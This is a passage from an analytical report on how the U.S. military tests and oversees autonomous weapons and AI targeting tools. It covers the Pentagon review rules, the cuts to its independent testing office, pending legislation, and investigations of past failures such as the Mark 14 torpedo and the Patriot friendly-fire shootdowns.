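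The weapon must also complete its engagements within a time and an area that fit the commander's intentions. If it can't, it has to stop or ask the operator for further input. Suppose a commander sends a drone to hunt for missile launchers in a valley for 20 minutes, having checked that no civilians are on the road. An hour later the road may be full of refugees, and the commander's assessment would be out of date. The limits restrict the weapon to the situation that a person assessed. They also cap what Scharre calls its damage potential.

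At the second review, the officials verify that the program has demonstrated what it promised earlier, that operator training is in place, and that lawyers have finished reviewing the weapon. Testing continues after fielding. When engineers change the software, testers must check that the critical safety features still work. The weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer covers it, and someone has to decide which changes are that big.

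### Exemptions and waivers

The Department of Defense exempts many autonomous weapons from senior review. The exemption covers weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship or vehicle against sudden or massed attack, provided that an operator supervises them and they fire at objects such as missiles and drones rather than at people. A Patriot missile battery guarding an air base in automatic mode would ordinarily qualify. The exemption also covers supervised weapons that protect deployed drones, and autonomous jammers and other non-lethal devices used against equipment.

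Exempt weapons still have to pass realistic tests and get the ordinary approvals for buying equipment. Treating them separately is reasonable because an incoming missile leaves no time for a person to approve each shot, and armies have used such defenses for decades. But the exemption relies on an operator who can step in before the damage becomes unacceptable, and stepping in is hardest during the fast, massed attacks the exemption was written for.

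The directive doesn't cover software that only recommends targets, because such software isn't a weapon. In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through a targeting platform called Maven, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 campaign against Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds. As long as people approve the strikes, no autonomous weapon is involved, but at that pace they may have little time to check each recommendation.

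In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews. A waiver doesn't formally remove the duty to test, which is in a different part of the directive. But senior officials use the reviews to confirm that the testing was good enough. Without them, the service that wants the weapon largely makes that judgment itself, unless the weapon is on DOT&E's list.

Congress cannot veto a waiver, but the defense law for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees of each one within 30 days. The notice must be unclassified and explain why the Pentagon granted the waiver and how long it expects the waiver to last. Basumallik and colleagues point out that a waiver could run past its expected end without a new notice, and they suggest that Congress require one.

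### An outside judge

Until the 1980s, each service largely judged its own weapons. The Army, for example, tested its own equipment, and the results went up through officials whose budgets and careers depended on the purchase. Members of Congress suspected that unfavorable results were not getting through. In 1983 they created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose civilian director reports to both the secretary of defense and Congress. By law, a major weapon cannot go into full production until it has completed operational testing and the director has reported on the results.

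One of the new office's first big cases was the Sergeant York, an armored anti-aircraft gun meant to protect tanks from Soviet helicopters and jets. It had a radar and two 40-millimeter cannon on an old tank chassis. A computer identified and ranked targets, and a gunner decided whether to fire. The Army started buying it in 1982 without realistic tests showing that it worked. In operational tests in 1985, the gun did not protect friendly forces well enough, and by then Soviet helicopters were getting missiles that could outrange it. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger cancelled the program in August 1985, after the government spent about $1.8 billion.

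Better engineering could not have fixed all of this. The Army had written its requirements in the 1970s, when it expected enemy helicopters to come closer, so a gun that met its specification could still lose the fight. Developmental testing would not have exposed that problem. Testing late was also expensive, because the Army had already taken delivery of dozens of guns. However, we can't infer from a single case how often DOT&E catches a bad weapon or delays a good one.

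### Cutting the office in half

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E cut from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members, according to Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office*. He said an internal review had found functions that were redundant or not required by law, and that the reorganization would save $300 million a year. He did not explain where the savings would come from, but most would have to come from contracts and other spending, because about 50 salaries add up to far less than $300 million.

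The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, examined the results a year later in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). GAO reports that the testing office had 89 authorized civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. The recovery has been uneven. In January, the group that covers land warfare had 5 of its original 19 positions, while the cyber group had 9 of its original 10.

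DOT&E's oversight list also shrank, for several reasons, from 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Based on the 2024 list, the office had about three programs per civilian position before the cut. With the shorter list, it had nearly six in June 2025, when it had the fewest civilian positions, and about four in January 2026. If it had kept all 265 programs, the June 2025 figure would have been almost nine.

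The staff who assess individual weapons told GAO that they had been assigned more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They thought troops were now more likely to get weapons with undocumented shortcomings. A stoppage on a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months, and they lost some of the secure rooms they need for classified work. They also worried that the services might use the middle tier of acquisition, a fast track for prototypes and quick fielding, to avoid some operational and live-fire tests.

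Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous weapons to be tested, whatever acquisition track a program uses. But DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, approves test plans only for major programs and others on its oversight list. A small autonomous drone in neither group can therefore go from design to fielding on its own service's test results.

GAO's evidence comes largely from the people doing the extra work, who have an interest in getting their colleagues back. They are also best placed to know what they no longer have time to check. A count of the defects they missed would be more convincing, but undocumented defects are hard to count before something goes wrong.

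### A month to adopt a new model

According to Kane and Chaudhry, Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive testing, contracting and hiring requirements not set by statute. The strategy also required the department to adopt frontier AI models, the most capable ones available, within 30 days of their release.

The board's power covers only non-statutory requirements, so it doesn't extend to the statute requiring a major weapon to complete operational testing before full production. Directive 3000.09 is department policy. Read literally, the board's power would cover much of the testing that the directive requires, though the directive has its own waiver procedure and the board might leave autonomous weapons to that process.

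The 30-day target applies to AI models, not weapons, and a month is long enough for some kinds of test. Evaluators could put 100,000 questions to a language model in that time. If it answered them all correctly, they could be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 3 in 100,000 questions of that kind. It would be much harder to find out in a month how a tired staff officer uses the model, or what an enemy could do to its sources of information. Those tests need people and exercises, and a faster model doesn't shorten them.

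President Trump's National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), signed on June 5, 2026, reinforced the strategy. It calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and, like the strategy, for deploying new models within about a month. One of its four pillars is assurance, meaning that AI should be reliable, controllable, and lawful. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum assigns no office or money to this work. The memorandum also gave Hegseth 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. That deadline passed on September 3, and no revised text appears to have been published by early December.

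In February 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic were in a dispute that was partly about whether these models are reliable enough for weapons. Anthropic wanted to keep certain limits on the use of Claude, including a ban on using it in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that frontier models were not yet reliable enough to run such weapons, though he did not rule them out for the future. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use Claude for any lawful purpose. By May, the Pentagon had cleared eight AI suppliers for its most highly classified networks, up from one.

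A supplier that says its own product isn't ready deserves some attention, because it normally has a commercial interest in saying the opposite. But Amodei's statement is not a test result. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which frontier models gave made-up answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions, but it dates from April 2025, which is old for this field, and recalling facts is a different task from telling a tank from a tractor. Neither Amodei's argument nor the benchmark shows whether a particular weapon, with a particular model inside it, works in the conditions where commanders mean to use it, which would be the question under Directive 3000.09.

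### The case for speed

In a war, the conditions of use can change before a test program ends. Both sides in Ukraine have altered their drones' radios and software within weeks to get around new jamming. If a drone spends a year in testing against older jammers, the results can be out of date by the time it reaches the front. A cruder drone sent to the front early may be better tested six months later, because combat has exposed its faults.

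The Pentagon's leaders also think its processes are too slow to keep up with its opponents. Hegseth's strategy memo, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A spokesperson for the military's counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat", as Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee also complains that the military is slow to buy new technology and to use lessons from modern battlefields. Even Kane and Chaudhry, who think evaluation has fallen behind, call the barriers the Pentagon cleared away "long overdue for removal".

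Delaying a defensive system can lead to deaths. Suppose it would take a year to finish testing a drone interceptor, that 120 drones will attack a base during that year, and that half of the drones that get through will each kill one soldier. An interceptor that stops only 40% of the drones would save 24 lives that year. Now suppose the interceptor might mistake a friendly helicopter with ten people on board for a drone. The interceptor would have to shoot down more than two helicopters that year to kill more people than it saved. A commander who refused the interceptor until every test was complete would probably be making a mistake.

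Some of the reviews may also be redundant. A former senior defense official told Defense One that shrinking DOT&E was unlikely to make equipment less safe, because the services run the tests and write the first evaluations themselves. DOT&E then writes a second evaluation, and if the two usually agree, the Pentagon is paying for duplicate work.

These arguments are strong, but the critics' best reply is that most of them support faster testing rather than less testing. In the interceptor example, the commander needs to know that the weapon won't hit more than 2.4 helicopters a year. If 1,000 friendly flights pass the base each year, the interceptor has to misidentify fewer than about 1 in 400. By the rule of three, 1,250 passes without a mistake would show this. Helicopters making 50 passes a day, with the radar on and the missiles switched off, would finish the test in 25 days. So an urgent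 need justifies postponing the rest of the test program, but it's a poor reason to skip this test.

The rules already allow for urgency. A supervised weapon that shoots down drones over a base is exempt from the directive's senior reviews, so those reviews can't be delaying it. The delay more likely comes from the ordinary process for buying and fielding weapons, which Hegseth's counter-drone memo is meant to reform, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. The Pentagon can speed up purchases without knowing less about what it is buying.

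As for redundancy, a second reviewer is useful when they make different mistakes from the first. Reviewers inside a service share its hopes for a weapon, so another from the same service adds little, and DOT&E is useful to the extent that it is independent. The former official's reassurance also depended on the testing standards staying the same. He or she thought changing them would be more serious than losing staff, and saw no such change in May 2025. Eight months later, the Pentagon had a board with the power to set some of those standards aside.

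The push for speed has not guaranteed results either. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the department set July 2026 as the deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, missed it, and had issued no statement about their status by mid-August. They add that troops will stop using a system if nobody has worked out how it fails, so a rushed release can delay the real adoption it was meant to speed up.

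Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, and its planners want it to reach initial capability by October 1, 2027. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the planners expect Hegseth to delegate whatever authority he already has, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

### Collisions off California

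In August 2025, Reuters reported on a Navy test of drone boats off the California coast the month before. One boat stalled, and while officials tried to fix the software fault, a second boat hit its side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. Two rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies, had built the boats. A few weeks earlier, another BlackSea boat had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water, and he was rescued.

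Reuters's sources blamed software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from other suppliers. Developmental testing can easily miss such faults because each company can test its own product thoroughly and find nothing wrong. The faults show up when the products have to work together at sea, around other vessels and with ordinary people at the controls.

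A few incidents don't show how often the boats fail, and both sides of the argument can cite them. Supporters of faster fielding can correctly say that the Navy put the boats in the water early, found the faults and seriously hurt nobody, which is what tests are for. The same faults could have been more dangerous if the Navy had found them only after sending the boats into a crowded strait, so it matters whether someone can require the test and then delay deployment until the faults are fixed.

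### Putting the rules into law

A defense secretary can rewrite Directive 3000.09, though Congress requires a briefing within 30 days of any change. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defense bill that would write the review process into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the bill as broadly favorable to autonomous weapons, and the committee urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The bill would spell out what human judgment requires, which the directive has not clearly defined. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop a weapon, and the weapon would have to record how it selected its targets.

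The committee would also create a repository of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. Near misses are more common than accidents, so they give an earlier warning. After an accident, target records would show investigators what the machine did and what its supervisor could have seen.

The bill would make DOT&E responsible for ensuring that these weapons work against adaptive adversaries, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut the office's funding by two thirds. The Senate text does not directly address the existing waiver for urgent need, so Basumallik and colleagues think it is unclear whether the waiver would survive.

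The House took a looser approach. The May 2026 subcommittee text of the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* gives the Pentagon a year to update the directive but requires procedures for identifying the commanders or operators who authorize, supervise and end each use of force. The new policy would also cover software that recommends or materially influences decisions about force, including targeting systems like Maven. The text has its own plan for reporting AI failures and protects people who report them in good faith from retaliation. After the most serious incidents, the department would have to confirm that any fixes in its plan were in place before use of the system continued.

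By mid-October 2026, the full House had passed its defense authorization bill, but the Senate's had cleared only committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). A new House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), followed on December 8. It includes sections on DOT&E's deputy directors, whose senior civilian posts the 2025 reorganization eliminated, and on an alternative testing pathway for certain weapons programs. On that date, the text was still a bill, and the rules for reviewing autonomous weapons were still a policy that the secretary could change.

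## Investigations of military failures

The case for testing weapons in realistic conditions comes largely from failures in combat and the inquiries that followed. An early example is the Mark 14 torpedo, which the U.S. Navy had hardly ever fired with a live warhead before American submarines carried it into the Second World War.

### The Mark 14 torpedo

A submarine captain chose the torpedo's target, but a secret device called the Mark 6 exploder determined when the warhead went off. Its designers wanted it to sense a steel ship's magnetic field and detonate under the keel, where an explosion does the most damage. If the torpedo struck the hull instead, a firing pin would set off the warhead. Each torpedo cost about $10,000, and the peacetime Navy was reluctant to blow them up. In 1926 engineers fired two torpedoes with magnetic exploders and live warheads at an old submarine, and one exploded.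 One success in two attempts is compatible with almost any failure rate, but the Navy ran no more live tests before the war.

Soon after Pearl Harbor, submarine captains began reporting that well-aimed torpedoes had no effect. The Bureau of Ordnance, the Navy office responsible for the weapon, blamed the captains' aim and their crews' maintenance. In June 1942 Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines based in Western Australia, had his crews fire torpedoes through a fishing net. The holes showed that the torpedoes were running about 11 feet deeper than set. Peacetime practice shots had not revealed this, partly because the practice heads were lighter than real warheads. The bureau disputed Lockwood's method, then ran its own tests and conceded in August that the torpedoes ran too deep.

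Once the torpedoes ran at the right depth, it became clear that many were exploding too early. In June 1943 Admiral Chester Nimitz, commander of the Pacific Fleet, ordered his captains to disable the magnetic exploder. The torpedoes then depended on the firing pin, which also failed. In July the submarine *Tinosa* stopped a large Japanese ship and then, from an almost perfect position, fired nine more torpedoes at its side, none of which exploded. Lockwood, by then in Hawaii, had crews fire torpedoes at a cliff and drop others from a crane. Square hits, which were the best shots, tended to jam the pin, while glancing hits often worked. American submarines did not have a reliable exploder until the autumn of 1943.

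Each fault had hidden the next. When a torpedo passes under a ship, its firing pin goes untested, and an early explosion can look like a hit through a periscope. The bureau blamed the captains' aim, which seemed plausible because captains do miss. But a test with a fishing net was enough to settle the dispute about depth, and the bureau could have run one before the war.

### Dhahran, 1991

The Patriot, an Army air defense system, has a longer and better documented history of failure. A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station with a small crew, and several missile launchers. The crew must authorize each shot in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless the crew stops it.

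Engineers designed the Patriot to shoot down Soviet aircraft over Europe. They expected a battery to run for a few hours and then move to avoid detection. In the 1991 Gulf War, the Army instead put batteries in fixed positions to protect bases and cities from Iraqi Scuds. These ballistic missiles fly at about 3,750 miles an hour, more than twice as fast as those aircraft. On February 25, a Scud hit a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The strike also wounded 97 people, and no Patriot fired at the missile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*.

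GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to how the computer kept time. When the radar detects something that might be a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will be next. The radar then looks only inside a small window, called the range gate, around that point. If the computer has the time wrong, it puts the window in the wrong place.

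The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, so the computer had to multiply the count by one tenth to get seconds. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer had only 24 bits in which to store it. Cutting off the remaining digits lost about 0.000000095 seconds per tick. In 100 hours the clock ticks 3.6 million times, and the loss comes to about a third of a second. GAO calculated how far this moved the window:

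| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the window (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

After about 20 hours of running, the window had moved too far for the radar to track a Scud. The battery guarding the Dhahran air base had been running for over 100 hours, so its window had moved five times as far.

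The error mattered because of an earlier repair. The prediction depends on the time between two detections, so the same small mistake in both times would have almost cancelled out. The mathematician Robert Skeel explained in *SIAM News* in 1992 that programmers had put a more accurate conversion into only some parts of the software, so the computer was subtracting an inaccurate time from an accurate one.

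The Army had evidence of the problem two weeks before the attack. On February 11 the office in Alabama that maintained the software received Israeli data showing that the window had shifted by 20% after eight hours. The staff confirmed the problem and released corrected software on February 16. On February 21 they warned users that "very long run times" could cause targeting errors, but did not say how long was too long. The new software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack.

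Nobody in the office had used the Israeli data to calculate when the system would fail. The shift grows in proportion to time, so a 20% shift after eight hours becomes 50% after 20 hours, which the engineers knew was enough to lose the target. A crew that knew this could have switched the system off and on again every few hours, which resets the clock and takes 60 to 90 seconds. The officials told GAO that they had assumed no other battery was running for eight hours at a stretch, which they could have checked by asking the crews.

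The Israelis had the data because they attached recorders to their Patriots. American commanders also had recorders but decided not to use them because they feared the recorders would shut the system down unexpectedly. The fear was reasonable under the threat of Scud attacks, but the decision meant that the Army learned about its own weapon from Israeli crews. The Army ran an endurance test only after the war.

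It's less certain that working software would have saved the soldiers. The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) reports that later analysis lowered the estimated share of Scuds destroyed by Patriots in that war from 40–50% to 5–10%. If the lower figures are right, a battery that tracked the Scud would probably have fired and missed.

Sending the Patriot to the Gulf was not necessarily premature, because Scuds were falling on cities and the Army had nothing better. Leaving it running for four days without knowing whether it could run that long is harder to defend, though GAO did not blame any individual.

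### The Tornado, 2003

Patriot batteries returned to the region in March 2003 to stop ballistic missiles during the invasion of Iraq. Their crews had no orders to defend against aircraft, but they could fire in self-defense at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

In the early hours of March 23, a British Tornado was descending toward an air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew's screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent it an electronic challenge, got no answer, and fired. The two airmen, Kevin Main and David Williams, died instantly.

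The British inquiry, summarized in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), found that the computer had applied its rules correctly. Programmers had based the description of an anti-radiation missile on the many types available worldwide, which made it so broad that a Tornado coming in to land fitted it. The board thought the description should have covered only the missiles Iraq was likely to have.

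Identification friend or foe (IFF) should still have saved the Tornado. In this radio system, a friendly aircraft automatically answers a coded challenge. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted code, Mode 4, and a simpler one, Mode 1. The Patriot's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the Tornado did not reply, most likely because its IFF had lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. Ground crew had checked the Tornado's IFF before the engines started, but the board found no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the mission. The Patriot crew couldn't try Mode 1 because nobody had loaded the codes. A power failure might also have prevented the Tornado from answering in Mode 1, but the board still counted the missing codes as a contributory factor.

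The battery also lacked information. Its main communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery. They could not see the wider air traffic picture, which would have made it easier to recognize a pair of Tornados returning to base. The inquiry describes the battery as operating "autonomously", a military term that here refers to being cut off from headquarters, not to the machine's own autonomy.

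According to the British board, the crew had about a minute to decide, and the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed if they had waited. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the US Army Research Laboratory, gives a figure of less than ten seconds. The figures may measure different things, such as the time until the supposed missile would hit and the time the crew had to act. The difference matters for judging the crew, who could have called the neighboring battery in a minute but could do little in ten seconds except trust the screen or ignore it.

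Theodore Postol, an MIT professor and longtime critic of the Patriot, doubted that the official account was complete. He told The Register that the battery's data recorder seemed to have been off, in which case the crew's word would be the only evidence of what was on the screen and whether they had challenged the aircraft. He also asked how the computer could have misidentified a Tornado flying at about 800 feet per second as a missile flying at more than 2,000. The board had the Tornado's own flight recorder and witness statements from both countries, but it did not answer his objections in its summary. If he was right about the recorder, the Army had lost the same kind of evidence as in 1991.

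### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before each shot, so they left the batteries in automatic mode but had the crews put their launchers on standby. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), the system could then track a target but could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready.

On April 2, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying a Navy F/A-18 back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk* when a Patriot battery near Karbala reported an incoming ballistic missile. Hawley writes that there was no missile and that investigators later attributed the track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. The officer in charge at the battalion command post, intending to prepare to fire, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. The interceptor, which used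 its own radar for the final approach, found White's jet instead of a ballistic missile and hit it, killing him.

Central Command, the US headquarters for the region, gave a somewhat different account. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), it said that two batteries and the command center all mistook the jet for a missile, and that each one's report made the others "increasingly confident". In that version, the command center ordered the launch of two missiles. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* adds that soldiers violated standard launch procedures, but the public summary didn't include which ones.

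In Hawley's version, a badly designed control turned a cautious order into a launch, while in Central Command's, people made a mistake and then acted on it deliberately. Hawley's account deserves weight because he had read the inquiry documents and interviewed people who knew about the case. However, Central Command released only a summary, so outsiders can't check his account against the full inquiry. In both accounts, the agreement between the batteries was misleading. Two reports of a missile are strong evidence if they come from independent sources, but these came from the same kind of radar, running the same software, in the same crowded sky.

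### What the Defense Science Board found

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside advisers to the secretary of defense, reviewed the Patriot's whole record in the war and judged its missile defense a substantial success. Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight engagements succeeded, the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage.

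The board then identified three weaknesses behind the friendly-fire incidents. Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was "puzzled" that nobody had ever fixed it. The different air defense systems did not share what they detected, so a battery could be "very much alone". The Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq's missile attacks were not heavy. In 30 days, there were nine missile engagements and some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

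When friendly flights outnumber missiles this heavily, even a very accurate system will produce many false alarms. Suppose the Patriot identified every real missile but also mistook one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. It would raise about four false alarms along with nine real ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would be wrong. At one mistake per 1,000 flights, it would raise 41 false alarms, and more than four out of five alarms would be wrong. A crew could trust a system with the same error rate during a Soviet attack, because there would be enough hostile aircraft to make most of its alarms correct.

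The Army Research Laboratory calculated that 18% of US Patriot engagements in the war were friendly fire, since two of the 11 targets the units fired on were friendly. With so few cases, the rate over many such wars could be anywhere from about 2% to 52%. The units fired on only about one in 20,000 friendly flights. That rate would be more useful to a pilot deciding whether to fly, and the rate per engagement to a crew that sees a missile symbol on its screen.

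False alarms were more common than shootdowns. Robert Riggs, a Dallas television reporter traveling with a Patriot unit, said that friendly aircraft had appeared on the screens as incoming missiles, and CBS-11 News (2004) later published an investigation that found the same. Riggs said that a representative of Raytheon, the manufacturer, ran into one command post shouting "Don't shoot!" In another incident, the pilot of an American jet mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy battery and fired on it.

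### Training and trust

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s. The general in charge of the Army's air defense center asked the laboratory how crews could stay alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that the Army had spent two decades making it harder for crews to handle that minute of panic.

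By his account, the Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for stopping Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost no friendly aircraft fly that high, and a few mistaken shots would matter little in a nuclear war. The Patriot covers lower airspace, which is full of aircraft from both sides. When it entered service in the 1980s, the Army told crews not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage every step, so crews switched the mode on against the Scuds in 1991. After the war, the Army believed the Patriot had been a triumph, and automatic operation became normal.

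The crew's job had changed from operating the weapon to supervising it, and Hawley found that their training had not kept up. They practiced set routines until they could do them quickly, and unit inspections tested the same routines. Nobody taught them when the computer was likely to be wrong, although operational tests had already shown that it sometimes misidentified aircraft. The prevailing attitude was "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". Psychologists call this automation bias, and laboratory experiments have produced it in many other kinds of work. After 1991 the Army also cut training time and put less experienced soldiers in the control stations. Hawley concludes that when the crew is badly trained, an automated system is in practice fully automated.

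Hawley had warned about this in 1992, in an early, unpublished version of a paper on automation and air defense. He says he also raised the problem with the people developing the system and its training, without success. Twelve years later, one of the Army's investigators told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened". This account favors Hawley, and people tend to forget warnings that came to nothing. But the Defense Science Board separately criticized the automatic operation and the training to trust it, and Hawley's 2007 study draws on two decades of test reports as well as on memory.

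Hawley's account of what happened next is less positive than most official ones. The Army added checks before firing and taught crews to question the computer's identifications. But when it tested new software in 2006, friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003 were "still all-too-frequent". Hawley reports that the request to release the software to units mostly left out the problems with crews and training. The Air Force had already taken a more drastic step after White's death by barring Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defense. That made friendly fire less likely, but ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission. No more missiles came before the end of the campaign, so the policy was never tested.

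### Who was held responsible

As far as the public record shows, nobody was held responsible for shooting down the Tornado. Central Command found that the crew had followed their procedures and rules of engagement. It found no negligence, and no one was charged or disciplined, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended formally reprimanding the officer at the command post, because he could have aborted the shot after the missile left the launcher. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair. He doubted that the crew knew they were shooting at a jet, and he saw hindsight bias in the board's reasoning. Central Command announced in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the soldiers responsible.

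It was probably right not to punish the crews. They had little time, the symbol on their screen was wrong, and they had been trained to trust the screen. The British board and the Defense Science Board both traced the deaths partly to decisions about software, doctrine and training that other people had made years earlier, with plenty of time to think. Neither board named those people. Hawley spreads the blame so widely, among designers, trainers, testers, commanders and his own profession, that no one person's share looks large enough to punish.

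### Normal accidents

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. These systems are interactively complex, which means that their parts affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators can't easily see. They are also tightly coupled, which means that one event leads quickly to the next, leaving no time to stop and think. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are built into the system, not because they are frequent.

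The F/A-18 case fits this well, at least in Hawley's version. Radar interference, the automatic mode, the standby rule and the interceptor's own radar were each manageable alone, but together they killed a pilot within moments. The standby rule was itself a safety measure, and Perrow warned that such measures can cause accidents by adding parts to a system already too complicated to follow. Hawley uses Perrow's term for the Patriot shootdowns.

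The loss of the Tornado is a less clear case of premature deployment. Several things had to go wrong at once, and Caplin (2004), a British defense minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. But most of the weaknesses were visible beforehand. Somebody knew that the codes were missing and the communications equipment had not arrived, and the Army could have kept the battery from firing in self-defense until both were in place.

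The failure at Dhahran was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense, because it came from a single error that grew at a steady rate for four days and that restarting the system would have removed. The Mark 14's faults did interact, but over months and years, which left ample time to find them.

Perrow's theory has two problems. Investigators can list many contributing causes after any accident, so they can make almost any failure look complex. Calling an accident inevitable can also excuse people too easily. Hawley himself points to air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carriers, where crews run complicated and dangerous systems with few accidents. They do this by staying wary even when things are going well, which he thinks Patriot units have never managed. Perrow's argument is most useful before deployment, as a reason not to put a fast automatic weapon in a crowded environment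 if a slower arrangement would work.

### Normalization of deviance

*The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, examines why NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986 even though its engineers knew that hot gas was damaging the rubber seals in the booster rockets. The designers had not expected any damage to the seals. When it first appeared, engineers analyzed it and decided it was tolerable, and the shuttle flew again. After it returned safely, the next case of damage looked less alarming because they had seen it before. Over several years, without anyone having to break a rule, they came to accept a warning sign as a normal part of flying. Then a seal failed on a cold morning, and seven astronauts died.

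Vaughan's concept of the normalization of deviance describes the Patriot between 1991 and 2003 better than Perrow's theory does. Tests kept showing misidentified aircraft. Officials classed these errors as isolated training problems to fix later, and Hawley writes that they never fixed most of them. IFF also kept failing in exercises, but no one died in them. Hawley says that developers and users "edged into" the situation of 2003.

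Her idea does not explain Dhahran. The software office took the Israeli data seriously and had a correction ready within five days. Its mistake was to assume it knew how crews were using the system. Her idea does not explain the Mark 14 either, because the Bureau of Ordnance refused to believe the faults existed, while NASA's engineers had measured theirs and come to accept them.

The two theories also call for different remedies. If an accident comes from complexity and speed, engineers need to simplify the system or slow it down, and another layer of review may make things worse. If it comes from people slowly getting used to bad results, review is the right remedy, preferably by outsiders such as DOT&E who have not grown used to them. Writing down before a test which results would stop the deployment also helps, because people find it easier to explain away a failure than to ignore a limit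 they set themselves.

### The cases nobody investigates

All this evidence comes from failures, and investigators seldom examine successes. The Defense Science Board was unusual in examining the Patriot's nine successful engagements along with the shootdowns. Crews with the same rote training, automatic mode and trust in the screen were responsible for both. In that war, these practices led to hits on enemy missiles more than four times as often as on friendly aircraft, but an inquiry that looked only at the Tornado and the F/A-18 might have concluded that they lead to disaster.

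The same gap limits what we can learn from warnings such as Hawley's 1992 paper, which looks prophetic after the events of 2003. To know how seriously to take the next such paper, we would need to know how many weapons drew similar warnings and then worked. If 50 worked and three failed, a warning would justify another test but hardly justify canceling the program. Nobody has collected those figures, and case reports can't supply them.

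Near misses would help, but most are poorly documented. Hawley mentions reports that Patriots almost fired on friendly aircraft in 1991, but the evidence is only anecdotal. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* recounts how the cruiser shot down a Navy jet over the Red Sea in December 2024 and narrowly missed a second jet with another missile. If both missiles had missed, the public might never have heard about either one. Case reports can show how a failure happened and which checks could have caught it, but not how likely another failure is.

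### The school in Minab

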